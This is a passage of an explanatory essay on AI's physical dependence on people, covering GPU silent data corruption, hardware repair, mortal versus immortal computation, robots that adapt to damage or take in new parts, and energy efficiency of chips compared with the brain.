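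*Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports 18 incidents of silent corruption, caused by 13 GPUs, in 35 million GPU-hours of monitored training at ByteDance. At this rate, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have one about every 19 hours. Older reports are broadly consistent. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) cites six interruptions from silent corruption during the Llama 3 run, or one per 3.5 million GPU-hours, and Google's estimate of one event every week or two while training its Gemini models. All these figures include only detected errors.

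Standard tests before training catch only about 70% of faulty GPUs, according to Lei and colleagues. They ran the same small training program 50 times on a GPU they knew to be faulty, and it went wrong only once. Their system checks the calculations during training. Most of these are multiplications of large tables of numbers, and the sum of each row of the result should match a much shorter calculation from the original tables. Rounding also causes small mismatches, so the system repeats suspicious calculations when the GPU would otherwise be idle. The checks slowed training by 0.86%.

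Once a team has detected an error, repeating only the latest training step may be enough to repair the damage. Altenbernd and Wiesner (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, found that this largely undid the harm, although they tested it on models of at most 1.3 billion parameters.

In these clusters, a few bad machines cause much of the trouble, whereas von Neumann assumed that all parts go wrong equally often, which he admitted was unrealistic. Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions from corrupted or invalid numbers to seven servers. At Lablup, three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times operators kept a server out of a job. Removing a handful of machines therefore prevents many failures. The body does something similar when it kills cells whose DNA is too badly damaged to repair.

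### What software can fix and what needs a technician

Software can detect a fault, restart a program, reset a GPU, reboot a server and move work to a spare machine, which is enough for many failures. The GPUs in Lablup's cluster reported an error code for ten of the 17 failures. According to the manufacturer's guidance, two of these needed only a program restart, six a GPU reset and two a server reboot, all of which can be done without touching the machine.

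A reset may only postpone the problem. Lablup's system automatically retried failed jobs, usually after about 11 minutes, but only four of 12 series of retries succeeded. Restarting the job by hand worked even less often, in 12.5% of cases. The software can exclude a machine that keeps failing, but it can't replace a cracked solder joint or a worn-out fan. A technician has to open the server and replace the part, or send it back to the manufacturer. *SIGMA* reports that users often waited a day or more for a faulty server to return to service.

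Lablup kept three of its 63 servers as spares, or just under 5%. If servers failed permanently at the IBM rate of 2–5% a month that *ReviveMoE* cites, and nobody repaired them, half would be out of use after somewhere between 14 months and three years. A person whose marrow stopped making red cells would lose half of them in about two months. Servers therefore last longer than red cells, but the body lasts longer than a cluster because it keeps making new cells, while a cluster depends on factories and technicians.

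### Mortal and immortal computation

A cluster has one great advantage over a body, because its most valuable contents don't depend on any particular machine. In 2022 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton called ordinary computing immortal for this reason. *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation* (2024) quotes him as saying, "The knowledge does not die when the hardware dies". Engineers build every computer of a given kind to carry out the same instructions in the same way, so a trained model's parameters work on any of them.

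Hinton contrasted this with mortal computation, in which a system learns to use the quirks of its own hardware. Its parameters are useless on any other hardware, so its knowledge is lost when the hardware fails. Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex produced a small example in the 1990s. He used simulated evolution to design a circuit that told two tones apart, and tested every candidate on a real chip. The final circuit relied partly on components with no normal connection to the rest, and it worked less well when he moved it to another part of the same chip. Hinton thought that giving up exact copies might allow much cheaper hardware that used far less energy.

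A brain is mortal in the sense that its knowledge cannot be copied into another brain. What a person knows depends on the strengths of connections between particular neurons, and another brain has different neurons with different connections. People pass on some of their knowledge by talking, writing and showing others what to do, but this is slow and leaves a lot out. The dependence on particular connections may also help to explain why the brain replaces so few neurons, since a new neuron would not have the connections that stored knowledge in the old one.

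Exact copying is possible because digital circuits, like von Neumann's restoring stage, push every signal back to a clear 0 or 1 before a small error can grow. Von Neumann also considered letting the share of active wires in a bundle represent any value between 0 and 1. This would carry more information with fewer parts, but even with 20,000 wires each operation would be accurate only to about 1%. After a moderate number of operations, he wrote, the results would look more like "a random sampling of numbers than mathematics".

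*Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence* (2023) objects that no computation is immortal, because software is only a configuration of hardware. A model's parameters do have to be stored somewhere, and the model would be gone if every copy were destroyed. But Hinton's distinction depends only on whether another machine can take over the computation exactly, which is possible for a language model but not for a brain.

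*Mortal Computation* (2023) makes the stronger claim that artificial general intelligence may need computation that is inseparable from its hardware. This is a version of the capability claim, and the fact that software can be separated from hardware does little to support it. Language models have learned mathematics and programming while remaining easy to copy. Copying even helps them learn, because copies can merge what they learn in a way that people can't. In the Meta cluster, each group of GPUs holds a copy of the same model, trains it on different text and combines the resulting changes with those of the other groups after every step.

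### Whether copying counts as repair

Suppose a server that runs a chatbot burns out, and an operator loads the chatbot's parameters onto another server. From the user's point of view, this is a complete repair, although the first server is still broken. The chatbot can do everything it could do before, whereas most people do not recover all their abilities after a stroke.

A copy protects a model only if it is free of errors. GPUs regularly exchange results during training, so a corrupted value can spread through the whole cluster, and the team then has to find a checkpoint from before the fault. In a later study of von Neumann's problem, Gács (1986) observes that information held during a computation decays and "must be actively maintained". Data stored on disks and tapes also needs maintenance, so archives keep several copies, check them against one another and move them to new equipment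 every few years. Software can do the checking and copying, but somebody has to supply the new equipment.

An AI system can therefore outlast any number of the machines it runs on by being copied to new ones, as long as they keep arriving, so the dependence claim is wrong in the simple version that rules this out. But copying doesn't reduce the need for fabs, power equipment and people who install servers, and how long chips last still affects how quickly the total stock of them can grow.

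Genes have lasted in a similar way. Individual animals die, but their genes can persist for hundreds of millions of years as each generation copies them into new bodies. Unlike a language model's parameters, genes also direct the growth of the bodies that will copy them. The parameters contain a good deal of information about how to make chips, but so far people and their factories have to make them.

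## Robots that rebuild themselves or adjust to damage

A robot that loses a leg needs people and a factory to get a new one, but it may still be able to walk on the others, as a three-legged dog does. Robots can respond to damage in three ways. They can change their behaviour, for example by limping, though this leaves the damage unrepaired. They can learn a new model of their own body and use it to work out how to move. Or they can change the body itself, by dropping, replacing or regrowing the damaged part.

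Feng, Wang and Zhu (2026), in *Self-evolving Embodied AI*, also distinguish between updating the software's description of a robot's body and altering the hardware. They review both kinds of work and conclude that no existing system combines them in a closed loop, in which the software decides how to change the body and then learns to use the changed body.

### Ashby's ultrastable machines

Ashby's homeostat was an early machine that changed its behaviour after a disturbance. In *Design for a Brain* (1952) he called its principle ultrastability. An ultrastable system constantly makes ordinary corrections, as an animal does when it moves away from heat. It also monitors a few essential variables, such as body temperature. If one of these leaves its safe range, the system randomly changes how it corrects itself until the variable stays in range again.

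Each of the homeostat's four units had a switch with 25 positions, which gave the machine 25⁴ = 390,625 possible settings. Ashby once joined two of the units' magnets with a glass fibre so they had to move together. The machine switched through its settings until it reached one that was stable with the fibre in place, without having to identify the fault.

Random search can be hopelessly slow. Ashby illustrated this with a row of wheels that must each stop at the right letter. Suppose there are 1,000 wheels, each has an even chance of stopping correctly, and a spin takes one second. If all the wheels have to come up right on the same spin, the average wait is 2¹⁰⁰⁰ seconds, far longer than the age of the universe. If someone can get each wheel right before moving on to the next, each takes two spins on average and the whole job takes about half an hour. Trial and error is therefore practical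 for a complicated body only if the learner can build on partial successes or already knows roughly where to look.

### What animals can do

*Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (Pezzulo and Levin, 2026) describes how the cells of planarian flatworms, which can regrow their heads, adapt to barium. Barium blocks the channels that carry potassium through cell membranes, and when the worms are put in water containing it, their heads quickly fall apart. The worms then grow new heads that work despite the barium by changing the activity of only a handful of genes out of tens of thousands.

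There are more than 10¹⁹ ways to choose five genes out of 20,000, so the worm can't be trying combinations at random. Pezzulo and Levin stress that these worms had never faced barium before. Their cells may still have had a general response to a disturbed balance of salts, which would have greatly narrowed the search.

Some tadpoles can learn to use an eye in the wrong place. In the original 2013 study, researchers gave tadpoles an eye on the tail and removed their normal eyes. In some of them, the new eye's nerve grew to the spinal cord instead of the brain, and about 19% of the tadpoles with this wiring learned to respond to coloured light.

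Newts can build the same organ from different numbers of cells. A cross-section of a newt's kidney tubule normally contains 8 to 10 cells. If researchers enlarge the cells by giving them extra copies of the genome, fewer of them form the same tube. When the cells are very large, a single cell forms the tube by bending around on itself.

Pezzulo and Levin draw five design principles from cases like these. Organisms are autonomous from the start and have their own goals. They grow out of active parts, such as cells. They continually rebuild themselves. They exploit the physics of their bodies, as McGeer's walkers did. Their parts constantly signal to one another, so that a goal of the whole body can direct what each cell does.

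The principle of rebuilding is the most relevant to damage. An animal's parts age, mutate and die in normal life, so its cells have to keep the body working with whatever parts they have. Engineers usually rely on error correction instead, so that software rarely has to deal with a faulty component. The biological approach is risky because cells with so much independence can stop cooperating and form a cancer. Pezzulo and Levin think machines avoid this for now because their parts have very little autonomy.

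Their advice that AI should follow these principles is a proposal, and Levin's laboratory receives funding from a company working on biology-inspired AI. The animal cases show how well cells cope with damage and disruption, but a machine might recover in some other way.

### Learning to limp

In 2006 Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson presented a four-legged robot that could work out the shape of its own body. It had eight motorised joints and two tilt sensors, and it started without a model of how its parts were connected. It made a random movement and recorded how its body tilted. A program then produced 15 models of the body that might explain the readings, and looked for the movement for which their predictions differed most. Making that movement showed which models were wrong. After 16 movements, the robot used the best model in a simulation to find a way to walk.

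When part of a leg came off, the robot repeated the same process, found that the leg was shorter and produced a new gait that moved it forward. After the damage, the program could change only the sizes of the limbs in its model, which made the test easier because it didn't have to work out what kind of fault had occurred.

The method needed few physical movements but about 250,000 simulated ones. Scientific American quotes Bongard as saying that a planetary rover can't make hundreds of thousands of real attempts, because it "may damage itself further or fall off a cliff".

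*Robots that can adapt like animals* (Cully, Clune and colleagues, 2014) describes a way for a robot to adjust to damage without diagnosing it. The robot had six legs and 18 motors, and 36 numbers described its gait. Even if each number could take only five values, there would be about 10²⁵ possible gaits, far too many to try one by one.

The researchers therefore did most of the searching before anything broke. A program simulated millions of gaits on an intact robot and sorted them by how much of the time each leg touched the ground. With five levels for each of six legs, there were 5⁶ = 15,625 possible kinds of gait. The program kept the best gait it found of each kind, producing a map of about 13,000 gaits with a predicted speed for each.

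When the damaged robot slows down, it picks a promising gait from the map, tries it for a few seconds and measures its speed with a camera. If the gait works badly, the program also lowers its predictions for similar gaits, such as others that rely heavily on a missing leg. The robot stops searching once it measures a speed above 90% of the highest speed it still predicts for any gait.

| Condition | Standard gait (metres per second) | Gait the robot found (metres per second) |
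|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| One leg without power | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| One leg missing | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Two legs missing | 0.05 | 0.17 |

Across the four kinds of damage, the robot typically took 66 seconds and eight trials to find a new gait, without identifying what was broken. With two legs missing, it walked at about half its undamaged speed. Without the map, a standard search through the 36 numbers found no gait that worked. Cully and colleagues also tested the method on a robot arm with 14 kinds of joint fault, and the arm usually recovered in under 30 seconds.

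Someone can carry a robot back to its starting point after each trial in a laboratory, but not in a collapsed building. *Reset-free Trial-and-Error Learning for Robot Damage Recovery* (Chatzilygeroudis, Vassiliades and Mouret, 2016) presents a method that let damaged robots learn while they continued their task among obstacles. Without human help, the robots recovered most of their ability to move.

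### One controller for many bodies

Cully and colleagues' method needs a new map for every robot design. In *LocoFormer*, Liu, Pathak and Agarwal (2025) instead trained a single neural network to control about 100,000 simulated robots. A program generated the robots at random, with two or four legs, sometimes with wheels, and with widely varying joints and weights. None was a copy of a commercial robot, and the network received no description of the body it was controlling.

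The researchers then tested the network on simulated versions of ten real robots that it had not trained on. Each robot had to move towards a goal in 1,000 settings with rough ground, and a score of 1 meant that it always reached the goal. LocoFormer averaged 0.96 without practice and 0.98 after five seconds of practice. Networks trained for each specific robot averaged 0.99. Another network, which received a description of each body but had a much shorter memory, scored 0.78.

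The network needs memory because it can learn little about a body from a single moment. If a knee is at the wrong angle, its motor may have failed, or the command to move it may have only just gone out. To tell the difference, the network has to compare a series of commands with what happened after them. Most earlier walking controllers could use only the last few hundred milliseconds of data.

LocoFormer receives 50 sets of readings a second and processes them in segments of 128. The network has several layers, each of which works on the results of the one below. Each layer can also use stored results from the previous segment, and those already contain information from the segment before that. With six layers, information can therefore come from the current segment and up to six earlier ones:

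(6 + 1) × 128 = 896 sets of readings, or about 18 seconds.

This is a form of in-context learning. The memory also carries over between attempts, and training rewards the network for its performance over several attempts, so a fall can be worthwhile if it helps the robot do better afterwards. When the researchers made a robot stand on two legs without ankle motors, it fell on its first attempt but walked steadily on its third.

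LocoFormer's network learns to tell bodies apart, though it doesn't build an explicit model of the body as Bongard's robot did. Liu and colleagues recorded the network's internal activity while it controlled four types of humanoid. The activity was similar for all four at first, but within five seconds it had separated into distinct clusters. The network had evidently inferred something about each body from the way it moved, though the clusters don't show how much.

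The researchers locked one knee of a real four-legged robot while it was walking. The robot tipped forwards, then shifted its weight back and was walking on its other three legs after two or three seconds. The network's training had not included three-legged robots. In a harder test, the researchers removed the lower parts of the legs. The robot stepped on the spot at first, but within a minute it was moving forward by swinging its thighs widely.

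The tests on real robots were demonstrations without published success rates, and all three researchers work for Skild AI, a robotics company. They locked the knee through software, whereas a real fault might bend the leg or make it drag. Training used about 500 times as much compute as training a controller for one robot, and the network controls only how a robot moves from place to place, not how it handles objects. Even so, the result counts against a broad version of the capability claim, because these robots adjusted within seconds to losing the use of a knee, although they neither made nor maintained their bodies.

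Systems with similar success rates can also differ in how hard it is for them to recover from problems. *Resilience Matters for Embodied Agents System* (2026) compares ten AI systems on 400 simulated household tasks. Two of them succeeded in 56.3% and 55.8% of cases, but one scored 4.8 times as high as the other on a measure of the extra planning, extra movement and added risk involved in recovery. A battery-powered robot might not have enough energy for the more demanding recoveries.

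### Robots that take in new parts

Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues (2025) built robots that can grow and replace parts of themselves. Their paper, *Robot metabolism*, sets two conditions for calling this process metabolism. The robot must grow through its own abilities, with physical help only from robots made of the same components. It may also take in only energy and material in the form of robots or robot parts.

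The robots are built from Truss Links, bars that can lengthen from 28 to 43 cm, with a magnet at each end that attaches to other bars at a wide range of angles. A single link can only crawl forwards and backwards. In the main experiment, six separate links started at the top of a sloping course. Three formed a triangle and the other three a star, and the two shapes then combined into a diamond with a tail. The diamond crawled off a ledge, leaned against an obstacle and folded itself into a tetrahedron, a pyramid with four triangular faces. The tetrahedron could topple itself onto obstacles that the flat shapes couldn't climb. Finally, it picked up a seventh link and used it as a walking stick.

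With the stick, the robot moved 66.5% faster down a 10-degree slope. It covered less ground per step, 0.198 body lengths instead of 0.267, but each step took 16 seconds instead of 36:

(0.198 / 16) ÷ (0.267 / 36) ≈ 1.67.

Its speed also became much less consistent because the robot tended to turn sideways. The standard deviation was about 75% of the average, compared with 2% for the tetrahedron without a stick. These figures exclude periods when a robot got stuck.

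The robot could also replace its stick. Each link is programmed to shrink and let go of its neighbours when its battery runs low, which Wyder and colleagues compare to the programmed death of a cell. In the test, the robot first attached itself to a spare link, and the old stick then let go and rolled away down the slope. The robot toppled twice to get into position, picked up the spare and was walking with it after a little over six minutes.

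In every physical experiment, an operator controlled the links from a keyboard, partly by starting prepared sequences of movements. Folding the diamond into a tetrahedron was especially difficult, and over 37 attempts the researchers adjusted the course while the operator learned the maneuver. They also ran 2,000 simulations in which the links moved at random for 20 minutes. A diamond with a tail formed in 44.3% of these, but a tetrahedron never did.

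The links also came ready-made. Each contained two motors, a small computer, a Wi-Fi antenna and batteries, and its materials cost more than $200. Wyder and colleagues compare a small set of robot modules to the 20 or so amino acids from which organisms build proteins. But each of these amino acids has at most 27 atoms before it joins a protein, and cells can make many of them, whereas the link's computer depends on a chip factory. A robot that takes in whole links is more like an animal that could live only on transplanted organs. Pezzulo and Levin similarly criticize self-constructing robots in general for still depending on outsiders to make their parts.

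Other robots change shape without taking in new material. Feng and colleagues mention M4, which can use its limbs as wheels, legs, hands or thrusters. They point out that such robots rearrange themselves within a design engineers have already fixed, and that robots which develop fundamentally new hardware for themselves have largely yet to be built.

Experiments by Wyder and colleagues show that a robot can replace one of its parts without a technician touching it, as long as a factory has made the spare. The researchers call the applications of their work "distant but inevitable" because they doubt that human engineers can maintain ever more robots. The experiments don't support the claim that these applications are inevitable. Mechanics already keep more than a billion motor vehicles running, so a large number of machines doesn't by itself make human maintenance impossible.

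### Materials that heal and machines made of cells

Some materials can close a cut without replacement parts. In 2017, researchers at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel made soft robot hands and grippers from a rubbery polymer whose chemical links break when heated and form again as it cools. Mild heating let the material flow back together across a cut. Researchers at Cornell later built a soft four-legged robot with sensors that detected punctures and healed at room temperature.

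Self-healing materials restore a damaged part without replacing it, which a modular robot can't do. However, the two sides of a cut usually have to touch, so the material can't regrow a missing finger. It also doesn't mend the motors and chips that the robot still needs.

In 2020 a group that included Bongard and Levin made xenobots, clumps of frog cells that could move and were less than a millimetre across. A program tried out different shapes in simulation, and a researcher assembled the most promising ones from skin and heart muscle cells. The xenobots lived for about a week on nutrients stored in their cells and closed up again after the researchers cut them.

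In 2021 the group reported that other xenobots could reproduce by pushing loose frog cells into piles as they swam in a dish. Some of the piles developed into new xenobots. The process normally stopped after at most two generations, but a shape designed by a program extended it to as many as four. The researchers had to supply the loose cells, just as Wyder and colleagues supplied the links.

Xenobots show that people can design a machine that heals itself. They also fit the suggestion by Roli and colleagues that a robot built from living cells might be an agent even if an ordinary robot isn't. But the designers of xenobots chose only the shape and cell types. The ability to heal came from the frog cells, so xenobots provide little guidance on how to make a motor that repairs itself.

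### Robots at work

Robots in ordinary jobs still depend on people for repairs. In November 2025 the American company Figure reported on a trial of its humanoid robots at a BMW factory in South Carolina, where they loaded sheet-metal parts for welding. The robots worked ten-hour shifts from Monday to Friday and ran for more than 1,250 hours over about 11 months.

Figure said the forearm failed more often than any other part. It had to fit motors, electronics and wiring into a small space, get rid of their heat and still move freely, and the constant movement strained the wiring. The company's engineers redesigned the wrist for the next model. A robot's forearm wears out with moderate use instead of getting stronger as a person's does.

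Some robots can already change their own batteries. In July 2025 the Chinese company UBTech showed a humanoid robot doing this in about three minutes. In January 2026 Boston Dynamics presented a version of its Atlas robot that changes its own batteries and runs for about four hours on a charge. A robot that ran for four hours and then took three minutes to change its battery would spend little more than 1% of its time on battery changes. People still have to make the batteries and maintain the charging station.

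Reliable figures for how long humanoids work between repairs are harder to find, since most information comes from the companies that sell them. In 2005 Jennifer Carlson and Robin Murphy found that a different kind of robot, ground robots used in the field by rescue teams and others, ran for an average of only 6 to 20 hours between failures. Today's humanoids may do far better, because robots have improved since then and a factory floor is much easier on a machine than rubble.

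People can help a broken robot adapt even when nobody can reach it. In 2006 one of the six wheels on NASA's Mars rover Spirit stopped turning. Engineers on Earth drove the rover backwards, dragging the broken wheel, and the rover kept working for another four years. A controller like LocoFormer might find such a solution by itself in seconds. On Earth, that could give a robot time to finish its job or get to a workshop, where a technician would still have to replace the wheel.

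## Energy use and the limits set by physics

A robot that runs on a battery has to power its computer as well as its motors. A human brain uses about 20 watts, whereas Nvidia's B200, an accelerator common in AI data centres, draws up to 1,000 watts. These figures mean little until we know how much computing each system does with its energy and whether physics sets the same minimum for both. Until then, they don't support the inference people sometimes draw from them, that living tissue has a physical advantage machines can't match.

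### Landauer's bound

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that erasing information always releases heat. A memory cell that stores one bit can be in either of two states. Resetting it to 0, whatever it held before, leaves only one possible state, so its entropy falls by *k* ln 2, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant. Total entropy can't fall, so the surroundings must gain at least as much, in the form of heat. At a temperature *T* of 300 kelvin, or about room temperature, the minimum is

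*kT* ln 2 = (1.38 × 10⁻²³) × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit.

The bound applies only to steps that lose information. Adding 2 and 3 and keeping only the 5 loses information, because 1 and 4 also add up to 5. If the 2 is also kept, no information is lost, because the 3 can still be worked out. A computer that never discarded information, called a reversible computer, could in principle operate below the bound. *Bits per Joule* adds that the bound applies to the heat a computer gives off, which is not necessarily the same as the energy it draws.

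Landauer's bound depends on temperature but not on material, so living tissue has no advantage. The bound is about 3% higher at body temperature than at room temperature.

Both chips and brains use far more energy than the physical minimum for erasing information. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a rough research note, assumes that one arithmetic operation on 8-bit numbers erases about ten bits, which means current chips use about 3 million times the minimum. Chicago Booth describes a study that put the figure at 50 quintillion (5 × 10¹⁹) times the minimum. That study counted only the 12 bits in each token a language model produces, not the bits erased in the billions of operations needed to produce it.

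In a brain, between 10¹³ and 10¹⁵ spikes reach synapses, the connections between neurons, every second. Dividing 20 watts by these numbers gives 7 million to 700 million times the minimum for one bit. A spike may do more than one bit's worth of work, and neurons also spend energy on upkeep, so this is only a rough comparison. Some processes in cells are much closer to the bound. Ribosomes, which build proteins, use only about ten times the minimum, according to a study cited by Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*

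### A brain and an accelerator

Carlsmith asked how many operations per second would be enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software. He started with the spikes that reach synapses and allowed 1 to 100 operations for each. This gives a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second, and he thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ is enough.

At full speed, a B200 performs about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so each operation uses about 0.44 picojoules (trillionths of a joule).

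| Estimate for the brain (operations per second) | Brain's energy per operation (picojoules) | Power B200s would need to match it |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 2 | 4.4 watts |
| 10¹⁵ | 0.02 | 440 watts |
| 10¹⁷ | 0.0002 | 44,000 watts |

On the low estimate, the chip is about 4.5 times as efficient as the brain. On the middle estimate, the brain is 22 times as efficient as the chip, and on the high estimate 2,200 times. The two would be equally efficient if matching the brain took 4.5 × 10¹³ operations per second, well within Carlsmith's range.

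The table overstates the chip's efficiency in practice, because accelerators rarely run at full speed. Less than half of the power in an AI data centre goes to the chips, according to *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026). If a B200 ran at 40% of its top speed and accounted for half of the building's power, its advantage on the low estimate would disappear. But a brain also depends on a heart, lungs and gut, and an adult's whole body uses about 100 watts on average.

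### Why operations are hard to compare

Carlsmith estimated how much computing would be enough to imitate the brain, which may be far more than the brain's tasks require. He illustrates this by applying the same kind of method to Nvidia's V100 chip, which has about 20 billion transistors and a clock that ticks about a billion times a second. Someone who didn't know how the chip worked might assume one operation per transistor per tick, or 2 × 10¹⁹ per second. The chip actually performs about 10¹⁴, so the estimate would be 200,000 times too high.

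The estimates for the brain could also be too low. If a simulation had to update every synapse each millisecond, instead of only when a spike arrived, it would need at least 10¹⁷ operations per second. Carlsmith gives less than a 10% chance that matching the brain requires more than 10²¹ operations per second. Landauer's bound provides a rough check, since 20 watts can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits per second.

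The comparison also depends on what counts as an operation. The brain may need only about four bits of precision, and a B200 can do four times as many 4-bit operations per joule as 16-bit ones. This alone would reduce the brain's advantage on the middle estimate from a factor of 22 to between 5 and 6. The task matters even more. When someone spends five minutes multiplying two ten-digit numbers, their brain uses 6,000 joules, while a chip needs less than a billionth of a joule. A chip would not necessarily be as efficient at recognising a friend in a crowd.

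### Raising a person and training a model

In February 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, objected to comparing the energy used to train a model with the energy a person uses to answer one question. He said that training a human also takes a lot of energy, citing 20 years of life and the food eaten in that time (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman gets defensive about AI’s massive electricity usage*).

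At an average of 2,000 kilocalories a day, that food contains about 17 megawatt-hours. Ostrovsky says that training a leading model recently took about 10²⁶ operations. Nvidia's H100, an older chip than the B200, can do 1.4 × 10¹² operations per joule, so the minimum would be

10²⁶ / (1.4 × 10¹²) ≈ 7 × 10¹³ joules, or 20 gigawatt-hours.

With the same allowances for slower running and the rest of the building, the total is about 100 gigawatt-hours, equal to the energy in the food that nearly 6,000 people eat while they grow up.

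Raising a child takes energy for heating, transport and schools as well as food. Ostrovsky compares the final training run of Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI, to the energy 4,000 Americans use in a year, which is the same as 20 years' energy for 200 Americans. He doesn't explain which uses of energy he includes, and a final run is less than a quarter of the computing that companies such as OpenAI use for research and development.

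The comparison changes once people use the model, because an upbringing produces one adult, while a company can copy a trained model as often as it likes. Spread over a billion users, 100 gigawatt-hours is 100 watt-hours each, about what a human body uses in an hour. But companies often replace a model within a year or so, whereas an adult may work for 40 years. Altman also wanted to count human evolution, but models benefited from that too, because they learned from what people wrote.

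### Energy per answer

Most of a language model's energy goes into answering questions, up to 90% over its life according to *The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference* (2026). Sam Altman thinks the fair comparison is between the energy a trained model needs to answer a question and the energy a person needs. TechCrunch's *Sam Altman would like remind you that humans use a lot of energy, too* quotes him as saying AI has probably caught up with people on this measure.

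In *TokWatt*, Bahi (2026) collected 134 published estimates and adjusted them to cover the whole server and the building's overheads. The table converts three of his central values into how long the same energy would power a human body.

| Task | Watt-hours | Brain at 20 watts | Whole body at 100 watts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short chat answer | 0.34 | 1 minute | 12 seconds |
| Answer with extended reasoning | 4.7 | 14 minutes | 3 minutes |
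| One task for a coding agent | 150 | 7.5 hours | 1.5 hours |

The figure for short answers is the best supported. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) measured a median of 0.24 watt-hours per text prompt to Google's Gemini app, including idle machines and cooling but not training. It reports that this was one thirty-third of the figure a year earlier. *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling*, a Microsoft study, estimates 0.31 watt-hours. Ostrovsky's figure for a free chatbot is 0.6 watt-hours, which includes a share of the energy used to develop the model. The figure for reasoning is much less certain. It ranges from 1.1 to 34 watt-hours, and nine of the ten estimates behind it come from a single modelling study.

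Altman's claim is therefore plausible for a question that would take a person several minutes, if the model's answer is as good. It is wrong for a question such as the capital of France, which a person can answer in a second with about one-sixtieth of the energy the model uses. A brain also uses nearly as much power when it isn't answering a question, so asking a chatbot instead saves almost no human energy.

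### What limits conventional chips

Much of a chip's energy goes into moving data. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023), a study for Epoch AI, estimates that a 16-bit operation takes about 0.15 picojoules and fetching one bit from main memory takes about 5. Fetching a 16-bit number therefore takes about 80 picojoules, over 500 times as much as the operation. In a brain, each synapse stores its own strength, so that value doesn't have to be fetched from a separate memory.

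A language model reads its parameters from memory for every token it writes. Servers save energy by handling many users at once, so that one reading serves all of them. *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026) found that without this sharing, an agent working through its steps one at a time used 63 times as much energy per token as a fully loaded server, partly because the GPUs sat idle while the agent used other software.

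Leakage also wastes energy, because a transistor lets a little current through even when it is off. Ho and colleagues calculate that 80 billion transistors, the number in an H100, would waste 520 watts with an older design but only about a hundredth of a watt with a newer one. Lowering the voltage would save a lot of energy, because the energy needed to charge a wire is proportional to the voltage squared, but it would make leakage a problem again by shrinking the difference between the "on" and "off" currents. Today's chips use about 700 millivolts. At the theoretical minimum of 36 millivolts, the two currents would differ by a factor of only about four, which is too little for reliable logic.

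Heat limits how closely engineers can pack transistors. An H100 chip gives off about 86 watts per square centimetre. In 2003 Victor Zhirnov and colleagues calculated that switches packed as tightly as physics allows would give off 5 to 10 million watts per square centimetre, even if each used close to the minimum energy. The surface of the sun gives off about 6,000. Designers can reduce the heat by spacing switches out or using them less often, but this limits the computing done in a given volume more than the computing done per joule.

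In December 2023 Ho and colleagues combined the energy needed to switch transistors and charge wires to estimate how efficient conventional chips could become. Their central estimate was about 200 times the efficiency of the H100, and their summary for Epoch gave a range of 50 to 1,000 times. Forethought still used the central estimate in 2025. The B200 has since reached about 1.6 times the H100's efficiency. GPU efficiency had been doubling every 2.7 years, and at that rate chips would reach the central estimate in the early 2040s.

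A chip at that limit could perform 10¹⁵ operations per second, Carlsmith's middle estimate of the computation needed to match a brain, on 3.4 watts, which is less power than a brain uses. Matching his high estimate would take 345 watts, which is more than a brain uses. The forecast leaves out reversible computing and chips that combine memory with calculation, either of which might be more efficient.

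### What brain-inspired chips have achieved

Neuromorphic chips copy some features of the brain. They keep memory next to the circuits that use it, and many compute only when an artificial neuron sends a spike, so inactive parts use little energy.

The clearest efficiency gains are in vision. *Spike-driven Large Language Model* (2026) reports that the Speck chip uses 0.7 to 15 milliwatts on typical visual tasks. IBM's NorthPole, which keeps memory close to its circuits but doesn't use spikes, was up to five times as energy-efficient as an H100 at recognising images, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026).

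Results for language are more modest. Abreu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2*, ran a model with 370 million parameters on Intel's chip. In preliminary tests it used half as much energy as conventional models on a small GPU for portable devices, and ran up to three times as fast. *Spike-driven Large Language Model* cites a tenfold energy saving in other work on the same chip. Abreu and colleagues redesigned their model to avoid the large multiplications that GPUs are built for, so the gains are not due to the chip alone. Their comparison with a small GPU also doesn't show that Loihi 2 would beat a data-centre accelerator serving many users at once.

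Neuromorphic systems have far fewer synapses than a human brain. Intel's Hala Point combines 1,152 Loihi 2 chips and draws up to 2,600 watts, but it supports fewer than 140 billion synapses, less than one seven-hundredth of the lowest estimate for a human brain. Copying some of the brain's methods has saved energy on particular tasks, but nobody has yet built a general-purpose system with the brain's efficiency.

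### Engineering and the electricity bill

Landauer's bound does not prevent a machine from being as efficient as a brain. Any present gap in efficiency is due to engineering, and manufacturers have had limited reason to close it. Ho and colleagues calculated that the electricity to run an H100 for five years would cost about $3,000, a tenth of the chip's price.

The gap does little to support the capability claim either. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity needed to match a brain with B200s would cost about 4 cents an hour on Carlsmith's middle estimate and $4.40 on his high one, before cooling and other overheads. Even the higher figure is less than many people earn in an hour. The cost would be prohibitive, at about $44,000 an hour, only if the brain needed something like 10²¹ operations per second.

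A mobile robot has less energy to waste. A computer drawing 440 watts would empty a two-kilowatt-hour battery in about four and a half hours, even if the robot never moved. The robot could send the work to a data centre by radio, but then it would depend on the connection.

Energy also matters more when many people use AI. If a billion people each gave a coding agent one task a day, at Bahi's figure of 150 watt-hours per task, the average demand would be about 6 gigawatts, roughly the output of six large nuclear reactors.

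## Chips, memory and electricity as limits on AI growth

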